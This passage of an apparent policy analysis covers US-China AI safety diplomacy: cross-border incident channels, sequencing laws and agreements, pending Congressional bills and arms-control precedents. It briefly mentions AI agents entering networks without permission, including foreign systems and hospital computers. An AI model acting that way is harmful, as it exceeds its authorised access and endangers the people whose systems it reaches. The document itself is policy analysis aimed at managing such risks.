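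A better rule would require a report whenever a model enters a system its developer had no permission to enter, however the incident began. Fifteen days is also too long for a crisis channel. Congress could require a short alert within a day for any incident that reaches another country and allow more time for the full report. California already has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

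China is weaker at the second link. Since November 2025, its network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Regulators designed that rule mainly for attacks on an operator's own network, so it might not cover a Chinese developer whose agent breaks into a foreign network. Beijing could extend the duty by regulation, but finding an agency with the expertise and authority to judge the report would be harder.

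The two countries' technical bodies are also poorly matched. The nearest Chinese equivalent to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is CnAISDA, a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although Asia Society reports that several of its members do. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in these institutions or in new ones. China's national computer emergency response centre, which already helps the internet regulator with AI security, seems a good candidate to house them.

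The governments also have to decide how much to reveal in an alert. The other side could learn from a full account of how an agent broke in and do the same, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. A first message could state which systems the agent reached, whether it is still running and how to block it, without explaining how it broke in.

Sisson, the Brookings researcher, told VOA that the two leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

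### China's two conditions and an American reply

The state broadcaster's post appeared shortly before the September talks, and many observers took it as Beijing's terms. It attacked Anthropic and set out two principles. First, the two sides should separate "a genuine security threat" from "what is merely technological competition". Second, Washington should show that its rules work on American companies before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. The post suggested investigating those companies, publishing the purpose and scope of their methods for identifying threats, and having third parties audit them.

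The Center for American Progress accepts the first condition as the right starting point, with a deliberately narrow definition that the two governments could widen later. It thinks Washington has mostly met the second. Besides restricting the Anthropic models, the administration got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Chinese open-weight models are exempt from the federal testing framework, so American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do.

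That reply makes a persuasive case that Washington restrains its companies, but a weaker one that it follows rules in doing so. The administration keeps its testing framework secret, so Beijing can't tell which models it covers or what happens when a model fails. The investigations and audits come from individual U.S. states, and the audits are more than a year away. Publishing an unclassified summary of the framework would do more to meet the condition than restricting Anthropic again.

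The US government also has new evidence to offer on audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The Center for American Progress proposed five results for the September talks. The governments have since achieved part of the list.

| Proposed result | Position in early December 2026 |
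| --- | --- |
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in September, but without named staff or a threshold |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing | None published |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general AI dialogue, with its next exchange promised for November |
| A joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | Not in the texts the governments published |
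| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control and pacing | Matching texts on AI's risks and benefits, with no commitment on pacing |

The definition may matter most, because the channel's threshold and the trigger for any later limit both depend on it. Trump said they had not gone into definitions when he was asked after the Shenzhen summit what safeguards he and Xi had in mind, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

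The United States could carry out the fourth proposal without China. The Center for American Progress argues that keeping a safety technique secret gives a country no lasting advantage, because a rival without it may lose control of a model and harm everyone. Even if only Americans published their research, Chinese developers might build it into open-weight models used worldwide. The think tank also wanted the talks to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face breach. It cites Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who thinks that honestly showing China what Americans have observed could greatly influence it.

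### Whether the law or the agreement should come first

The United States could pass a law before negotiating an agreement, pass it afterward, or write both so that their obligations start together. The best order depends on what a country loses by acting alone. In the earlier example where a state is worse off if it slows down alone, it loses 3 units. If both states slow down, each gains 2, and if only its rival slows down, a state gains 5.

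Suppose Congress orders a slowdown without conditions, and China follows with probability *p*. The United States can expect 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3, so the law pays only if *p* is above 60 percent. Suppose instead that the American slowdown starts only when a Chinese one does, and China accepts with probability *q*. The United States then expects 2*q* and can't lose. The unconditional law is better only if

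5*p* − 3 > 2*q*.

If *q* is 30 percent, *p* has to be above 72 percent. But *p* would probably be lower than *q*, because if America had already slowed down, China would get 5 by racing ahead and only 2 by slowing down too.

Putting the agreement first creates the same problem for China. If Beijing slows down as soon as it signs and Congress then rejects the necessary law, China gets a payoff of −3. With the same payoffs, it should sign only if it thinks Congress is more than 60 percent likely to pass the law. Beijing has the advantage that it can usually order its companies to comply without a contested vote. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student essay published by China Focus, counts perhaps two dozen frontier organisations across the two countries, most with ties to the state. That makes a rule easier to enforce, but Congress still has to write the American rule.

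VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the presidents' understanding on military decisions is not in any written statement. The understanding doesn't need a vote in Congress, but it also gives Congress nothing to put into law.

If a limit is burdensome, the company's and the states' obligations should therefore start together. Congress has used a similar condition for nuclear testing. In 1992 it banned American tests after 30 September 1996, with or without a treaty, unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, but the United States still chose not to resume testing.

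Someone has to decide whether a condition of this kind has been met. Seismographs could settle most cases for nuclear tests, but with AI an American official would have to judge whether a Chinese waiting period was comparable to the American one. A president who disliked the limit could always find that it was not. The law should therefore specify what evidence is enough, such as confirmation by evaluators with access to the main developers in both countries.

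The law should come first for precautions that benefit a country by themselves, such as incident reporting and government testing. Such a law would also meet Beijing's second condition and give officials practical experience they could discuss with their Chinese counterparts.

### What the pending bills would let a negotiator promise

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy put forward the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill from July. The table also includes the AI Kill Switch Act.

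| Bill | What an American negotiator could promise | What she still could not promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators will test frontier models before anyone uses them, even inside the company, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow | Most of this within 18 months of passage |
| MONITOR | No advanced American model will come out without approval | A limit on pace |
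| FRONTIER, as revised | Independent organisations will assess models, and Washington can block a dangerous one | A binding federal safety standard |
| AI Kill Switch | Washington can order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful commercial systems | Reports on unreleased models or on accidents during tests |

The SAFE AI Act would support the most useful promises by letting CAISI make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Because the bill would allow these limits rather than impose them, a negotiator could offer to use the power on the day China introduced a comparable limit, and Congress would not need to write a special clause.

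The MONITOR Act would suit an agreement on testing before release because it would turn the administration's informal control over releases into a licensing system that Beijing could read about and compare with its own. But a developer can speed up its research with a model it never releases, so the licence would not address the most dangerous kind of race.

According to the think tank FAI, the original FRONTIER Act would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports, while the revised version would let stronger state laws stand. This would help negotiators, who could point to state rules already in force while a federal system took shape.

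The Kill Switch bill would give a negotiator less, but a foreign government could take its penalties seriously. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Their ban would support the largest promise the United States could make to other states, which is never to build such AI. But it would bind the United States before China had offered anything, so an American negotiator could not trade it for a Chinese ban.

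Timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. If it became law in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, four months before Trump's term ends. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, so a negotiator could promise those first. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking expert advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so they could also make the reporting duties start sooner.

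None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. But Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back and has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. A formal treaty would also need votes from 11 Republican senators.

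His administration has fought a much milder proposal, a Republican-sponsored Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in February 2026, and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

A deal with China may be the most likely way to change Trump's mind. If he and Xi set up their joint guardrails, he will need a law to make American companies follow any they dislike. As in Bonn, a promise to another country could give him a reason to accept a policy that many Americans already want.

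### Restraint as a signal

Without a law or an agreement, one government can show restraint and hope to persuade the other that cooperating is safe. Patell and Guest (2026) examine a version of this idea in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They worry that other countries might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. Restraint here means a credible promise not to use such power to threaten another country's survival. The United States could make that promise without slowing its AI development.

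Promises are easy to make, so the paper examines actions that require a sacrifice. Its main finding is that a sacrifice proves little about the United States' intentions if the country bears the same loss whatever it does later. An aggressive state would make the same sacrifice, because it has even more to gain from reassuring its rivals until it is strong enough to dominate them.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a state with a large AI lead gets 40 by behaving peacefully, while an aggressive one could get 100 by exploiting the lead. Both kinds of state need to avoid an attack in the meantime. If spending 30 on a public gesture would prevent one, both will spend it, so rivals can't use the gesture to tell which kind they face. Suppose instead that the state deposits assets worth 70 with a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. Exploiting the lead is then worth only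 30, so even an aggressive state does better by behaving peacefully. A peaceful state loses nothing because it gets the deposit back.

Patell and Guest see two problems with such deposits. Powerful AI might make the gains from domination so large that no deposit could match them. A country's intentions can also change, because new people take office or its leaders become more ambitious as their power grows. They think restraint becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure whether AI can deliver overwhelming power, since those rivals may need only some reassurance to decide against an attack.

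Slowing down is in one respect a better signal of peaceful intent, because it gives up part of the lead that an aggressive state would want to exploit and so hurts such a state more than a peaceful one. But the rival can use that time to catch up, as it could during the pause that Lifland proposes. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

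The Soviet Union tried this kind of restraint with nuclear weapons. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration doubted his motives and carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

On 27 September 1991, six years after Gorbachev's offer, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. This time the other side reciprocated, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Each leader had reasons to act even if the other did nothing. The United States hardly needed the weapons Bush was giving up, and both leaders feared losing track of Soviet warheads as the Soviet Union fell apart.

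A government that slows AI development as a signal can limit its loss by keeping the slowdown short. If slowing down alone for a year loses 3 units, five weeks might lose about 0.3. The United States could announce the end date in advance and name the Chinese step that would extend the slowdown, such as admitting evaluators to one leading lab. If China did not take that step, American developers would return to full speed on schedule.

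## Keeping an agreement alive when relations worsen or governments change

Two governments can separate AI safety from trade and Taiwan to get an agreement signed, but either can link the issues again at any time afterwards. China did this with its US climate talks in 2022.

### How a separate track gets caught up in other disputes

American officials had wanted to work with China on climate change whatever else the two countries were fighting about. In September 2021 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told the American climate envoy John Kerry that this would not last, because climate cooperation might be an oasis, but an oasis in a desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. Two months later the countries announced a joint working group on cutting emissions in the 2020s.

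In August 2022 US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi spent less than a day in Taiwan. Two days after she left, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States. It also suspended talks on climate, drugs, cross-border crime, legal help in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants. Climate talks resumed that November, after Biden and Xi met in Bali, but the governments took another year to agree to start their climate working group.

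Kimmel lists similar pullbacks after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese jet. In July 2024 China halted talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

A government that wants to protest looks for something visible that it can stop without losing much. It will stop a track if the protest is worth more to it than the track, as may be the case when the track consists of two meetings a year. If its own officials rely on the track every week, it has good reason to protest some other way. China could pursue its own climate policy without the talks, so it lost little by suspending them. Parallel steps like those Sheehan proposes share this weakness because either government could break off the meetings, though the precautions themselves would continue.

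China and the United States now discuss AI alongside some of the subjects on which China suspended cooperation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions cooperation on drugs and the return of illegal immigrants, and reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. If AI safety becomes part of that plan, a dispute over any other part could delay it. Bessent said after Shenzhen that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions, according to AsiaOne. But that assurance does not cover disputes over other subjects, and China suspended the climate talks for reasons unrelated to the climate.

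A track can also disappear without a quarrel, as the Geneva AI channel did when the US administration changed. Asia Society mainly blames the channel's staffing. The leaders of the American delegation did not work for a body that could test a frontier model or decide what happened to one, and the State Department envoy's position disappeared along with the channel. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the governments held no second meeting in the eight months Biden remained in office after Geneva. They had not set a date for one, so the new administration could let the channel lapse without cancelling a meeting.

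### Why the Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They agreed to keep their ships clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and stop aiming guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes at each other. Each side would report collisions through its naval attaché, and delegations would meet every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave notice.

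The negotiators left out two subjects that could have prevented the agreement: fixed minimum distances between ships, which the Soviets wanted and the Americans refused, and the movements of submarines, which neither side wanted to discuss.

The last round of negotiations continued in Washington in May 1972 while the US Navy mined North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships were using. The annual reviews continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and after it shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. A dispute over a Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 review, but the navies held it later that year. John Lehman, then US Navy Secretary, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved.

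Navies ran the agreement, which helped because admirals responsible for bringing their ships home safely had less interest in using it to protest over Afghanistan. Captains used the signals in their ordinary work at sea, not only in a crisis. The delegations also kept their complaints private, so neither government had a public position to defend.

Those features may not have been enough without a shared interest. By 1972 both navies sailed the same oceans and had ships to lose. The United States and China signed a looser version in 1998, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up annual meetings but contained no rules of conduct. China mainly objected to American ships and aircraft watching its coast at all, so it had little reason to make the watching safer. Godek and Elmgren would model an AI dialogue on these annual meetings, which were among the three sets of military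 talks that Beijing cancelled over Pelosi's visit. The meetings did not resume until April 2024.

An AI incident channel looks more like the Soviet case as long as it deals with accidents, because either country's AI agents could end up in the other's hospital computers. If Washington used the channel mostly to complain about Chinese hacking and distillation, it would soon look more like the 1998 talks.

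### The AI dialogue by the same standards

Trade officials run the US-China dialogue on AI on both sides. At the September talks in New York, China's top trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, announced that a working group would continue the next day, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Sky News Arabia reports that the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the Miami summit. If the truce collapses, the same officials who are supposed to schedule the next meeting on AI will be preparing tariffs and countermeasures.

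The obvious alternative is the State Department's arms control bureau, which Asia Society calls the natural home for the arms-control side of the dialogue. But China's decision in 2024 to halt nuclear talks over Taiwan suggests that the dialogue would be no safer there. A better arrangement would leave Bessent and He Lifeng in charge of the politics and give the incident channel to technical bodies that don't deal with trade or Taiwan. These bodies have little authority, but enough to pass on a warning.

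CAISI, the American testing centre, is not yet a stable place to put technical staff. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. KJZZ reports that Trump also replaced the White House cyber director in November, so a channel based in the White House would also have changed leadership without an election.

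The Department of Energy has done better. Its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, under both Biden and Trump. The laboratories' staff are mostly career scientists, and the work didn't need a new political appointee to restart it. Including two or three permanent officials from such a body, with named Chinese counterparts, would make the channel much harder to lose in January 2029.

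**Meeting dates.** The September texts promised only one further exchange, by November. The American and Soviet navies were scheduled to meet every year, whether or not their countries' leaders were meeting. The AI dialogue has so far depended on presidential summits, which were frequent in 2026 but may not be in 2027. If the text set dates for two technical meetings a year, a government would have to cancel one openly to stop the talks.

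**Routine use.** *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Operators on the hotline between Washington and Moscow built that habit by sending each other test messages every hour. The Chinese military had no such habit in 2023, when it left the US defence secretary's call unanswered. The AI channel could begin with a weekly test message and a monthly list of minor incidents that companies have already made public. Neither would reveal a secret, and staff would learn how the other side describes problems before they had to handle a serious one.

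The dialogue's remit covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, so a Chinese official could reasonably say that those benefits depend on chips, which would reopen the argument American officials had in Geneva. The incident channel should therefore have its own short text that covers accidents and leaves benefits to the dialogue.

A narrow channel needs less political support to survive, but it also achieves less. Weekly test messages are unlikely to slow a race, though they would keep two groups of engineers in contact until their governments wanted something more ambitious.

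### The case for talking without signing anything

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes the strongest case against binding limits. It supports regular dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but warns that these can drift into binding limits that an honest country would obey while a dishonest one pulled ahead. Its evidence is two treaties, one that a party left and one that a party secretly broke.

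The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their battleship tonnage. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave. R Street argues that by then the other navies had spent years designing ships around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

British shipbuilding gives this some support. A follow-up treaty limited battleships to 14-inch guns but let its members move to 16-inch guns if Japan stayed out. Japan refused to sign, and the United States used that clause. Britain was short of time and kept 14-inch guns for the class of battleships it began in 1937. Japan began building the Yamato, with 18-inch guns, later that year.

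But the other countries had warning of Japan's withdrawal. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, so its limits lasted until the end of 1936. The United States also had fewer warships than the naval treaties permitted, because Congress had not paid for them and did not authorise the navy to build up to the limits until 1934. The treaty is good evidence that countries should prepare for a partner to leave, but weaker evidence that they should never have signed.

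R Street's second case is more damaging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built an enormous secret programme after signing it. R Street is wrong to say the other parties never saw this coming, because the United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, a year after anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. But the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and without inspectors nobody could prove otherwise. Russia admitted the programme in 1992.

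Even here, the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, because President Nixon thought the country did not need them. The convention's flaw was that a state could cheat and still look respectable by belonging to it. Its members later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001.

Neither case is evidence that a modest early step does harm, because both treaties went straight to limits on weapons. One was made without enough preparation for a member's exit, and the other had no way to detect cheating. Leaving a commitment unsigned does not avoid these problems. From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests without a treaty while they negotiated one. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series that it had obviously been preparing,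 and the Americans were not ready to match it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was binding, but it weakened neither navy, and an American captain could see for himself whether a Soviet ship was aiming its guns at him.

R Street is therefore right to oppose a cap on AI training that nobody can check. It says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. This is too pessimistic about chips and waiting periods, which inspectors could check, though neither government has yet let them in. R Street's advice is wrong for the incident channel. A signed page naming the staff, the threshold and the next two meetings would not slow the development of any American model, and it would give the next administration an existing arrangement to continue.

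R Street fears that talks will drift, with finance ministries negotiating limits they don't understand so that they have something to announce after a summit. Bessent's understanding on military AI is a little like this. The remedy is to adopt each new limit only once there is a method for checking compliance with it.

### Whether long talks help the country that is behind

McGuire objects instead that Beijing uses safety talks to get the technology it needs to catch up. Kimmel describes sceptics who go further and say that drawn-out talks themselves benefit China by postponing changes to a status quo it likes. If the American lead is eight months, a one-year delay in export controls would matter a great deal.

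Talks can help the lagging country in this way only if the leading country holds something back to keep them going. Washington did not hold back in November 2026, when it restricted China's access to rented chips three days before Trump met Xi. This is roughly what McGuire recommends. The meeting still went ahead, which suggests that Beijing values the contact enough to put up with some pressure.

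The next round could go differently. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop the "spiral" of export controls and work on the friendlier members of Trump's team before Miami. Xi met Trump at the airport, which Chinese leaders had almost never done for anyone in almost five decades. If Trump softened the chip rules to protect his friendship with Xi, and AI safety was part of that friendship, the sceptics would have been right.

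Kimmel responds that the disputes should be kept separate. Economic officials should keep discussing export controls in their own meetings, as they already do. Washington should act alone on subjects such as censorship, where the two countries will never agree. That leaves the AI dialogue to cover risks that would hurt both countries, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. China gains no advantage over the United States by dragging out talks on those risks, since it stays exposed to them while the talks continue. Washington could also discourage delay by announcing that no export decision will wait for the AI dialogue, and then keeping to that.

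### Signs that a sequence has stalled

A stalled track is harder to spot than a suspended one, because the meetings continue and both governments can keep calling the talks constructive.

**Meetings without new text.** The September summit produced matching texts, but the Shenzhen summit produced only Bessent's unwritten understanding and Trump's promise of guardrails. One meeting without new text means little, because negotiators often need several to agree on wording. If the Miami meeting also ends without published text on AI that goes beyond September's, the sequence has probably stalled.

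The United States and China have yet to define an "incident", a "major" military operation or human control. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the countries don't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Vague wording can help two sides reach an agreement, but it becomes a bad sign when nobody has the job of making it precise. In 2015 the two countries promised not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking if the "intent" was to help their own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived.

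**Missed dates.** The next exchange was due by November. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had taken the promise to refer to the Shenzhen summit itself. If the presidents' meeting there counts as the exchange, the governments met their deadline, but their technical experts may not have met. Postponing a meeting to a new date is ordinary, and the climate talks resumed after three months. The Geneva channel is a worse case because a second meeting was never scheduled.

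**New conditions from other disputes.** Washington says that China has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths, metals that many electronics depend on. Beijing wants an end to what it calls unilateral restrictions on trade. Both complaints will come up in Miami, and neither is a problem for AI safety as long as it stays in the trade talks. A warning sign would be an official saying that the incident channel will get its staff once the rare earths arrive or the November chip rule is gone.
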